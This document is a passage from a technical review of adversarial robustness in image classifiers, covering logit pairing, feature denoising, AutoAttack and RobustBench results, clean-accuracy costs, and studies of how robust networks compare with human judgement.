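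Xie and Yuille's results support this explanation. They changed the settings one at a time and found that only the strength of the training attack mattered much. Training with a 30-step attack instead of a ten-step one raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 3.3% to 23.0%, but raised accuracy under a ten-step attack only from 47.3% to 48.8%. The ten-step test therefore gave nearly the same result for a network with some robustness as for one with almost none.

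Pairing contributed little to the 23.0%, since the same training without it gave 20.9%. Training on adversarial pictures alone gave 39.2%. Xie and Yuille attribute the lower results from mixed batches to batch normalisation, which computes one mean and spread for two very different kinds of picture. When they normalised clean and adversarial pictures separately, training on both gave 38.3%, and adding the pairing term lowered this to 35.3%.

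ALP may still be useful for other purposes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) reports that ALP made a network's predictions much more stable under ordinary noise, blur and simulated weather.

### Denoising inside the network

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) started from the observation, also made by the winners of the 2017 competition, that a small perturbation grows from layer to layer. In the middle of a ResNet-50, the values for a clean picture were high mainly around the object, while those for its adversarial version were also high across irrelevant background. Xie and colleagues put the cleaning inside the network, rather than cleaning the picture itself as the 2017 winners had, and trained everything together.

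Their best *denoising block* uses non-local means, an older method for removing noise from photographs. Let xᵢ be the list of values that a layer produces at position i of its grid. The block replaces it with a weighted average over all positions,

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(θ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ) / √d) / Σₖ exp(θ(xᵢ)·φ(xₖ) / √d),

where θ and φ are linear maps that the network learns and d is the number of values at each position. Positions that match well under these maps get more weight. If a perturbation creates a false signal in one patch of sky, averaging it with other patches of sky should mostly remove it. This is the same computation that transformers use to exchange information between patches.

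Averaging can also remove useful detail, so the block passes y through another learned linear map, W, and adds the result to its input:

output = x + W·y.

Removing W lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and the network didn't train without the residual connection. Xie and colleagues put four of these blocks into a ResNet-152.

Training used only adversarial pictures. For each picture, the training attack chose a random target and took 30 steps of one grey level within ε = 16. It started from the clean picture in 20% of batches and from a random point within the limit in the rest. Even without the extra blocks, training took about 52 hours on 128 graphics cards.

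The table compares the result with the networks above. All attacks use random targets with ε = 16, and any wrong label counts as an error.

| Network | Steps in training attack | Accuracy, 10-step attack | Accuracy, 2,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP, original settings, ResNet-101 | 10 | 38.1% | 2.1% |
| ALP, ResNet-152 | 10 | 47.3% | 3.3% |
| ALP, ResNet-152 | 30 | 48.8% | 23.0% |
| Adversarial pictures only, ResNet-152 | 30 | 52.5% | 39.2% |
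| The same with four denoising blocks | 30 | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The denoising network's accuracy fell ten points as the attack went from 10 steps to 100, but only three more from 100 to 2,000, and had nearly levelled off by the end. This is good evidence that longer runs of the same attack would reduce it little further. The attacker also had the gradients of the denoising blocks, whereas the attacker in the white-box tests of the 2017 denoiser did not have that denoiser's gradients.

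The method also won the defence track of CAAD 2018, where a picture counted only if the defence classified it correctly under all 48 competing attacks, with changes of up to 32 grey levels. The winning entry, a larger network with more blocks, scored 50.6% and the runner-up 40.8%. When Xie and colleagues applied the same rule to the 2017 winner, it scored 0.04% against five of the best attacks from its own year.

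### How much the blocks contributed

Most of the robustness came from adversarial training. Under a 2,000-step attack, the ResNet-152 without denoising blocks kept 39.2% accuracy, and the blocks added 3.4 points. To check whether this gain came only from the network's larger size, Xie and colleagues tested blocks with the same number of extra weights but no averaging. These helped less than any of the denoising versions, including one that took a simple local mean.

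But the denoising blocks also raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean pictures, from 62.3% to 65.3%. Accuracy under attack was about 65% of clean accuracy with the blocks and 63% without them, so much of the gain under attack came from better classification overall rather than special resistance to perturbations. The improvement in clean accuracy is specific to adversarial training, since the blocks made no significant difference to a ResNet-152 trained on clean pictures.

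Xie and Yuille later obtained almost the same gain without adding new blocks. Batch normalisation uses the current batch's statistics during training but stored averages during testing. Using the stored averages for the last ten of 110 training epochs raised the plain network's accuracy against a 2,000-step attack by 3.0 points, to 42.2%.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin, Martens and colleagues tested the published networks with and without the blocks on 1,000 pictures, using untargeted and random-target attacks. They also trained their own pair of networks for a limit of four grey levels. All four networks are ResNet-152s.

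| ε (grey levels) | Denoising blocks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Targeted success, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16 | Yes | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 4 | No | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4 | Yes | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |

At 16 grey levels, the blocks saved 12 more pictures in 1,000 from the untargeted attack, and at four grey levels they saved eight fewer. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found that the denoising network was more robust than the other published network under their ordinary untargeted attack, but that the two were about equally robust under a stronger attack that tries many target classes in turn.

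A broader comparison was more favourable to the denoising network. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues ran untargeted white-box attacks on eight ImageNet models, and the denoising network was clearly the most robust. The comparison can't show whether the denoising blocks helped, because none of the other seven models had the same training without them. Dong and colleagues credit the training.

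### The husky and the malamute

At the same ε, the denoising network kept 42.6% accuracy against attacks aimed at a random class, but only 7.5% against attacks that counted any wrong label as a success.

Suppose a network gives the photograph logits of 10 for husky, 9 for malamute and 2 for airplane, and an attacker can, within the limit, lower the husky logit by 2.5 and raise one other logit by 2.5. An attack aimed at "malamute" succeeds easily, because it raises malamute to 11.5 and lowers husky to 7.5. An attack aimed at "airplane" also lowers husky to 7.5, but it raises airplane to only 4.5. The malamute logit probably falls too, to perhaps 6.5, because it depends on many of the same features as the husky logit. Husky still has the highest logit, so the picture counts as correctly classified under attack.

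Suppose that, for each of 1,000 dog photographs like this one, an attacker can change the network's label to any of the 119 other breeds but to no other class. A random target is another breed about 12% of the time. If the remaining attacks leave the label unchanged, the network's accuracy under random-target attack is 88%. Its robust accuracy is zero, because the attacker can make it mislabel every photograph by choosing another breed as the target.

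Real networks are less extreme, since an attack that misses its target often produces a third label, which also counts as an error. For the denoising network, 42.6% of labels stayed correct in one test and 38.0% became the target in another, which leaves roughly a fifth with some other wrong label. Random-target accuracy therefore depends on both how hard distant classes are to reach and how often a failed attack causes some other error.

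The networks trained for four grey levels come closest to the husky example. The untargeted attack cut their accuracy from about 69% to about 39%, but attacks with a random target succeeded on at most 0.5% of pictures. A test that reported only the targeted rate would make the networks look nearly invulnerable.

Kannan and colleagues' reason for ignoring confusions between breeds is fair for attacks but not for defences. Engstrom and colleagues point out that forcing a chosen label is harder than causing any error, so an attack that can do it is stronger, but a defence that stops only targeted attacks is weaker. Someone who cares only about gross errors could report the targeted success rate or count confusions between similar classes separately, but 42.6% would still not be a robust accuracy.

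Random targets weaken the training as well as the test. The training examples seldom include an attack towards the class the network is most likely to confuse with the true one, which for the husky is one class in 999. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that training on untargeted examples gives more robust networks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

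The size limit also contributes to the low untargeted figures. At 16 grey levels, Qin and colleagues saw parts of other objects appear in the attacked pictures, and they doubted that the changes were still imperceptible. All their networks had less than 8% accuracy at that limit. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021), which used a different network and test, reports similarly low accuracy under AutoAttack, at 1.5% for a denoising ResNet-50 and 0% for one with logit pairing.

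### Steps, restarts and targets

An attack can also fail because of its starting point, and extra steps don't always fix this. Mosbach and colleagues showed how much the starting point matters by attacking networks on Tiny ImageNet with random targets and ε = 16. They first used ten steps of two grey levels, then 400 steps of four. They then repeated the longer attack from 100 random starting points and counted an image as correct only if none of the runs succeeded.

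| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALP network released by Kannan and colleagues | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial pictures | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial pictures, with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Only adversarial pictures | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Only adversarial pictures, with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

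The released network came first in the ten-step test and last in the other two. Its high clean accuracy comes partly from earlier training on the full ImageNet. Pairing added about four points when half the training pictures were adversarial, but when all of them were, it added almost nothing and lowered clean accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining gains came from real robustness or from bumps in the loss surface that their attack still hadn't crossed.

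Accuracy that levels off as an attack takes more steps doesn't prove robustness either. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a network for small photographs whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps. When the attack also used 1,000 random starts, accuracy was 52.9% on a sample of the test pictures.

The choice of target can matter even when any wrong label counts as success. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with an example that varies a single value, adapted here to the husky. In this version, raising the value brings malamute's score closer to husky's but never above it within the limit, while lowering the value lets wolf overtake husky. An untargeted attack moves towards whichever wrong label scores higher at its starting point, so if it starts on the upper side, it moves towards malamute and fails. If half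 of all starting points lie on each side, at least one of two untargeted runs from random starts succeeds 75% of the time. Aiming one run at malamute and the other at wolf always produces a wrong label.

On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues found that targeting just the two highest-scoring wrong classes in turn beat an untargeted attack that used the same amount of computation, on all three networks they tested. Targeting all 999 wrong classes would be more thorough, but Qin and colleagues left it out because they estimated it could take several days on 50 graphics cards. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends running both targeted and untargeted attacks, partly because many untargeted attacks lower the correct class's score while targeted ones raise another's, and the two don't always find the same adversarial examples.

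Accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without knowing ε, the number and size of the steps, the number of starts, the rule for choosing targets, and whether a wrong label other than the target counts as an error. Even with these details, a result covers only one setting, and which of two defences is more accurate can depend on the setting. Dong and colleagues compared two adversarially trained networks for small photographs and found that one was more accurate than the other under attack at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. They therefore recommend plotting accuracy against ε and against the number of steps. The second plot distinguishes a network whose accuracy falls to zero after ten steps from one that takes 100, although an attacker who runs enough steps defeats both.

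## The most robust ImageNet classifiers since 2023

*RobustBench*, now a common test that fixes most of these settings, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For ImageNet, it uses 5,000 validation images and allows each pixel value to change by up to four grey levels (ε = 4/255), a quarter of the limit in the 2018 tests. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.5% of the clean images correctly, but none under attack. The best entries classify nearly 60% correctly under attack, and two results outside the ranking exceed 70%.

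### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks and fixed their settings for all networks, so that a tester can't weaken the test by choosing settings badly:

1. Untargeted APGD, the version of PGD with adaptive step sizes, uses cross-entropy.
2. Targeted APGD aims at nine wrong classes in turn and uses a different loss.
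3. Targeted FAB also aims at nine wrong classes, but looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to each.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

A picture counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all four. Targeted APGD tries to lower the ratio

(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)),

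where y is the correct class, t the target and z₍ₖ₎ the k-th highest logit. The numerator is the correct class's lead over the target. Suppose the four highest logits are husky 10, malamute 9, wolf 6 and fox 4, and the target is wolf. The ratio is 4/5. If every logit were 100 times as large, the ratio would still be 4/5, but the husky probability would be so close to 1 that the gradient of cross-entropy would practically vanish. Dividing by the spread of the logits therefore removes one simple cause of gradient masking.

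Eighteen of AutoAttack's 20 runs are targeted, but their targets are the highest-scoring wrong classes, which for a husky are mostly other dog breeds. AutoAttack also counts any wrong label as a success, so it measures robust accuracy rather than targeted success rate.

A face classifier in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows why testing robustness with one attack isn't enough. When attacks could change each pixel by at most about eight grey levels, the classifier got 88.8% of pictures right under Square Attack, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each of two versions of APGD. No picture was classified correctly under all four attacks, so the few that it got right under one version of APGD were misclassified under at least one other attack.

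*RobustBench* also restricts which defences can enter. In general, a defence must have usable gradients, give the same output each time and run no optimisation while classifying. These rules would have excluded the random resizing defence that came second in the 2017 competition. If a specially adapted attack lowers a model's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the ranking uses the lower accuracy.

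MeanSparse modifies a trained network by suppressing small variations in its internal values. *VanillaBench* lists a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, a large vision transformer, as the most robust ImageNet network, with 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. *RobustBench* gives it 58.9%, slightly less than the same Swin-L without MeanSparse. The likely reason is an adapted attack that replaces the suppression step with a smoother one when computing gradients. According to RobustBench's website, such an attack lowered the accuracy of another MeanSparse network on small photographs from 44.8% to 42.3%.

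### The leading networks

The best-known large networks in the ranking come from the ARES project, which trained a Swin-L and a ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet alone. MIMIR first teaches a network to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses a ConvStem, made of several small convolutions, in place of the layer that first divides the picture into patches.

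Two results are much higher. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion web images in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used computer-generated images in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. The table combines these results with *RobustBench*'s figures from May 2026. Dashes mark details missing from its sources.

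| Network | Weights | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | – | ImageNet and synthetic pictures | – | 71.5% |
| ViT-g/14, Wang and colleagues | 1,013 million | ImageNet and about 1.3 billion from the web | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| Swin-L, MIMIR | 197 million | – | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| Swin-L, ARES | 197 million | ImageNet | 78.9% | 59.6% |
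| MixedNUTS, which combines two networks | – | – | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ARES | 198 million | ImageNet | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem, Singh and colleagues | 198 million | ImageNet | 77.0% | 57.7% |

Small differences in this table, such as the six images out of 5,000 that separate the two Swin-L networks, may be due to chance. The gap of more than 11 points between those networks and ViT-g is far too large to be chance.

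The newest networks in *RobustBench* date from 2024, so its top entry is a poor guide to the current record. *NADD* (2026), which uses a diffusion model to clean each picture before classification, reports the highest ImageNet robustness among the methods it compares. Such methods usually involve randomness, which *RobustBench* doesn't allow, and attackers defeated the random defences of 2017 by adapting to them. Comparing *NADD* with the networks in the table would require an attack equally well adapted to it.

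### What raised the figures

The most robust ResNet-50 in *RobustBench* from 2019 scores 29.2%. A wider ResNet from 2020 reaches 38.1%, the XCiT-L12 transformer from 2022 reaches 47.6%, and the ARES Swin-L from 2023 reaches 59.6%. These networks differ in both architecture and training, so their scores alone don't show which mattered more.

The effect of training is easier to isolate with Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L. One Swin-B from 2022 scores 38.3%, and the ARES version scores 56.2%. Both have the same architecture, so the difference of nearly 18 points came from training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) lists another Swin-B at 47.4%, trained without strong *augmentation*, which means randomly altering the training pictures to add variety. The ARES version used strong augmentation and 300 passes through ImageNet, but it isn't clear how much each contributed.

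Larger networks were also more robust, though the gains shrank with size. In the networks of Singh and colleagues, accuracy under attack rose from 49.5% for a ConvNeXt with 29 million weights to 56.1% with 89 million and 57.7% with 198 million. They started from networks already trained on clean images, which reduces the adversarial training needed. Their largest ConvNeXt processed 128 million training images, counting repeats, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of that of the ARES ConvNeXt-L, which processed 384 million. This comparison excludes the earlier training on clean images. The ConvStem probably added little accuracy, since the ARES ConvNeXt-B scores 55.8% without one.

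Wang and colleagues made much larger adversarial training runs practical by doing most of the training on small images with weak attacks. Their usual schedule starts with 112×112 images and one attack step, then finishes briefly at 224×224 with three steps. On a ViT-B, using smaller images in the first stage cut that stage's computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, accuracy was only 39.3%.

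Because web pictures have captions instead of ImageNet labels, Wang and colleagues used a fixed text network from the CLIP family to turn each caption into a vector. The image network learns to turn an attacked picture into a vector close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. Class names can serve as captions when the network classifies ImageNet pictures.

The next table shows the effects of network size, data and training length. The attack is 20-step PGD, so the accuracies under attack aren't directly comparable with AutoAttack results. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection of about 13 million labelled pictures, and LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are collections of captioned web pictures.

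| Network | Data besides ImageNet | Pictures processed in the first stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
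| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-H was only 0.2 points more accurate under attack than the smaller ViT-L. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the gap was 2.2 points. More varied data also helped without extra training, raising ViT-L's accuracy under attack from 54.7% to 56.1%. Wang and colleagues had found that longer training on ImageNet alone brought shrinking gains, so the larger network evidently needed more data to benefit from its extra capacity.

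The best architecture also depends on scale. Trained on ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt-B was 1.7 points more accurate under attack than a ViT-B, but with LAION-400M, a ViT-L beat a ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points. Going from ViT-H to the billion-weight ViT-g added only 1.2 points under AutoAttack. Training ViT-g took about 12 times as much computation as training the ARES Swin-L.

Wu and colleagues reached a similar accuracy by scaling up synthetic data and the network. During training, the loss oscillated and the network then overfitted to its adversarial examples, so they changed the training to limit this. Pan, Tang and colleagues suggest in *Rethinking RobustBench* that generated training pictures may resemble the test pictures closely enough to inflate robustness scores. That possibility needs a direct check before anyone treats the 71.5% as better than ViT-g's 71.0%.

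### Other norms and larger limits

The leading networks were trained against L∞ changes, but an attacker may prefer to change a few values a lot. Wang and colleagues compared networks under AutoAttack with three separate limits: an L∞ size of 4/255, an L2 size of 2 and an L1 size of 75, all for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Network | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ARES | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
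| Swin-B, ARES | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem, 224-pixel pictures | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same network, 320-pixel pictures | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Each of these limits allows some changes that the others forbid. The L∞ limit allows every value in a 224×224-pixel image to change by four grey levels, which gives an L2 size of about 6, three times the L2 limit. The L2 limit allows a few values to go from black to white, which the L∞ limit forbids. Training against small changes everywhere partly protects against concentrated changes, to the degree shown in the L1 column.

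Larger pictures make the L2 and L1 tests easier, because the same total change has to cover more values. An L2 size of 2, spread evenly, is 1.3 grey levels per value at 224 pixels but only 0.9 at 320. This probably explains much of the ConvNeXt-L's improvement on those two tests. It can't explain the L∞ gain, since that limit applies to each value separately. ViT-g finished its training on 336-pixel pictures, so the fair comparison is with the ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels. ViT-g still leads by 14.2 points under L2 and 12.9 under L1.

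Neither *RobustBench* nor Wang and colleagues report ImageNet results for an L∞ limit (ε) above four grey levels. Accuracy falls as ε grows, but a single result doesn't show how fast, so comparing the 71% at four grey levels with the denoising network's 7.5% at 16 doesn't show how much progress has been made.

Robustness to blur, noise and simulated weather is a separate problem from robustness to adversarial attacks. *RobustBench* reports that an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 correctly classified 36.1% of images altered in these ways, against 39.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The WideResNet was also less accurate on clean images, at 68.6% against 76.7%, which is enough to account for the difference.

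### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without comparing it to that of an ordinary network. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, adds this comparison for 30 robust ImageNet networks from *RobustBench*. It pairs each with an ordinary network of the same architecture, using accuracies from the torchvision library or the paper that introduced the architecture. It also compares each robust network with a public list of 105 ordinary results, using the median and the best result up to the year the robust network appeared.

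| Ordinary network used for comparison | Its clean accuracy | Mean difference for robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 83.1% (median) | −8.5 points |
| Median of the public list | 82.6% | −9.5 points |
| Best result up to the same year | 91.0% (median) | −17.8 points |

The first row comes closest to showing how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training. The individual differences run from −20.5 to +0.4 points, so one robust network was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The last row also reflects other advantages, because the 91.0% belongs to CoCa, which was trained on billions of web images, while 29 of the 30 robust networks used no additional data. *VanillaBench* also gives 91.0% as the best result without extra data, so it evidently failed to separate networks with and without extra data here.

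Even the matched comparison is imperfect. Where torchvision offers two versions of a network, *VanillaBench* uses the one with the original training recipe instead of the improved one. This can understate the loss in clean accuracy, because some of a modern robust network's accuracy may come from better training. *VanillaBench* also matches modified architectures, such as those with a ConvStem, to the nearest standard version. The average can be checked against XCiT, whose three ordinary versions have clean accuracies between 80.4% and 82.7%. The robust versions are between 72.3% and 74.0%, a loss of about eight or nine points.

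As robustness has improved, the loss of accuracy on clean images has shrunk. Mean clean accuracy was 62.6% for robust networks from 2019 and 77.4% for those from 2024. The ten most robust networks average 77.9%. Among the ranked networks, MixedNUTS comes closest to the accuracy of ordinary networks, with 81.5%, because it combines a robust classifier with a more accurate ordinary one. ViT-g reaches 83.9%, which is above the median for ordinary networks but seven points below CoCa, a fairer comparison given ViT-g's training data.

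### Robust networks and human judgement

A network that keeps its label when pixel values change slightly behaves more like a person in that respect. Researchers have hoped that adversarial training would also bring its class boundaries closer to those that people use. Earlier experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs gave this some support. When a robust network and an ordinary one labelled a picture differently, people tended to agree with the robust one.

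Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, set robust ImageNet networks against each other instead. They used a ResNet-101, a ViT-B/16 and the ARES ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, all trained for four grey levels. For each picture they chose two networks and gave each its own target class, for example "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. If p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities, and A and B their target classes, the search minimised

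−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x).

This sum is close to zero only when each network is nearly certain of its own target.

The search adjusted the input to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet classes, instead of starting from a photograph. The input was 128 numbers that vary the picture and two that set the mix of the target classes. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidates per round, for up to 500 rounds, and moved towards the better ones. It used no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't interfere with it.

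Reznik and colleagues used eight classes, which gave 56 ordered pairs of targets, and four networks, which gave six pairs. For every combination, they ran at least eight searches and kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement, for a total of 1,008. The pictures contain object-like forms, some easy to recognise and others hard to describe.

Sixty people then judged 168 pictures each, giving ten judgements per picture. They chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each predictor matched an individual person's choice.

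| Predictor | Agreement with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| Majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |
| One of the two networks used to make the picture | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the four networks, on pictures made with two others | 64.6–72.0% |
| One of 17 further robust networks | 60.7–73.2% |

The second row is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the average over the four had to be about 50%. The two networks being compared always prefer opposite labels, so each human choice matches exactly one of them. The finding is that none of the four did better than the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network that shared people's preferences would have scored about 86% on its own pictures, and its opponents would have scored below 50%.

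The four networks agreed with people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, so unclear pictures don't explain the disagreement. When people said they were certain, the majority choice of the others matched theirs at least 92.6% of the time, but no network matched them more than 52.6% of the time. On a measure that also took account of confidence, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly (0.10 and 0.15, where 1 is perfect), and the two transformers showed no clear match.

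The 17 further networks are better evidence of a general gap, because Reznik and colleagues hadn't used them to make or choose the pictures. On average they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Pairs of networks agreed only 67.2% of the time, so the networks didn't share a different set of answers. Their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%, but the more robust ones didn't agree with people more often. Network size and clean accuracy made no clear difference.

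These pictures were unusually hard for robust networks because the search had selected them to make four such networks disagree. Agreement on ordinary photographs would be higher. Researchers also can't run the same search against one person's brain, so people may have individual weaknesses that the experiment couldn't expose.

The networks' robust accuracy covers only pictures within four grey levels of a photograph, so the result doesn't contradict it. Adversarial training doesn't directly constrain where the boundaries between classes lie elsewhere. Robust networks may therefore share some human sensitivities, as the earlier experiments suggest, and still separate lions from race cars at a different point than people do. Reznik and colleagues expect more L∞ robustness alone to help little. They suggest training classifiers to model what pictures of each class look like, which improved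 agreement with people on digits and small photographs but hasn't been tested in this way on ImageNet.

### How often an attacker could choose the label

*RobustBench*, *VanillaBench* and Wang and colleagues publish no targeted success rates for these networks. Their robust accuracies count all wrong labels the same way. Reznik and colleagues' pictures have chosen target labels, but they come from a selection of the best searches. The pictures could also differ from a photograph by any amount, and the target had to rank above only one other class.

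AutoAttack still gives a rough upper limit on the success rate of targeted attacks. The ARES Swin-L classifies 78.9% of clean images correctly and 59.6% under attack, so AutoAttack causes errors on about a quarter of the images the model had classified correctly. For ViT-g, the share is about 15%. A targeted attack can't produce a chosen wrong label on a larger share of those images unless it finds errors that AutoAttack missed.

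The rate at four grey levels is probably far lower for a random target. Qin and colleagues' two ResNet-152s, trained for the same limit, gave a random target label at most 0.5% of the time. Attacks that accept any wrong label succeed less often against the newer networks, so a rate below 1% would be unsurprising for them. Their AutoAttack scores don't show that the rate would stay this low at 16 grey levels, where targeted attacks often succeeded against the denoising network.

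## Why a small change can reach any label

Changing colour values by an average of about half a grey level was enough to make Inception v3 assign a randomly chosen target label. Researchers still disagree about why such small changes are enough. One recent explanation is that the images a network classifies as a cat, for example, are so widespread among all possible images that some lie close to any picture. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how widespread these images are.

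### Sampling everything a network calls a cat

For each class, Salvatore and colleagues consider the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9 (0.8 in their ImageNet tests). They call this set the network's *perceptual manifold*, but this section uses the simpler term "class set". Most images in the set look nothing like photographs.

Each sample starts as noise, in which every colour value is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each step moves the image along the gradient that raises the log-probability of the class, then clips the values back to the valid range. The steps repeat until the probability passes the threshold. This is a targeted attack with no starting photograph and no limit on the size of the change. Up to a million samples were collected per class.

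They then computed the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, which are all at right angles to each other, the ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

For pictures with only three values, if the variances are 4, 4 and 4, the ratio is 12² / 48 = 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the total is still 12, but the ratio is 12² / 102, or about 1.4. The second group still varies in three directions, but most of the variation is in one of them.

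The table compares the ratio for each class set with the ratio for real photographs of the same kind. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Values per image | Class set | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
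| CLIP, scenes such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially many images to a class that people would not put them in.

CLIP has no fixed classes, so an image counted as matching a text if the cosine similarity between their vectors reached 0.6. This is a high threshold, since real photographs score only about 0.3 with a simple description and white noise scores about 0.25. Images that matched the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had the same participation ratio as images that matched descriptions of real scenes, and both looked like noise.

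Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios and required the search to move the noise further to reach the class set. The same trends held for 13 ImageNet networks. In the few cases with the lowest ratios, the samples began to resemble objects. One network with a robust accuracy of 71% had ratios of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and its samples for these classes were recognisable animals. Samples from a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, whose ratios ran from about 1,400 to 3,000, still looked like noise.

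### Why a set with more dimensions is closer

A random point in a room is usually closer to a large sheet of paper than to a long thread, because the sheet can match the point's position in two directions and the thread in only one. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise by modelling a class set as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, in a space with D dimensions and with a randomly placed centre. The expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

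(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when the difference is squared. Each direction in which the set doesn't extend therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other directions, the nearest member of the set can match the image, unless the image lies beyond the set's edge. The second term covers that case.

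For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072, and Salvatore and colleagues drew the radii at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19. The squared distance is then about 509 for a set with 20 dimensions and 179 for one with 2,000. For a full-dimensional set the formula gives about 11, though they give about 50 in their text. The squared distance between two random images is 512.

Size matters in this formula as much as dimension. If R is close to zero, the two terms add up to about D/6 whatever d is, so a tiny set is far from most images even if it has full dimension. The participation ratio doesn't measure size, because multiplying all the variances by the same number leaves it unchanged. Every class set of this kind also has full dimension in the strict mathematical sense, because a network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, and an image above the threshold therefore stays above it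 after a small enough change in any direction.

### How much of the dimension is the starting noise?

The samples begin as independent noise and stop as soon as they pass the threshold. If the search barely moves them, their variation is mostly that of the noise. For N samples of untouched noise with D values each, the participation ratio should come out at about

N · D / (N + D).

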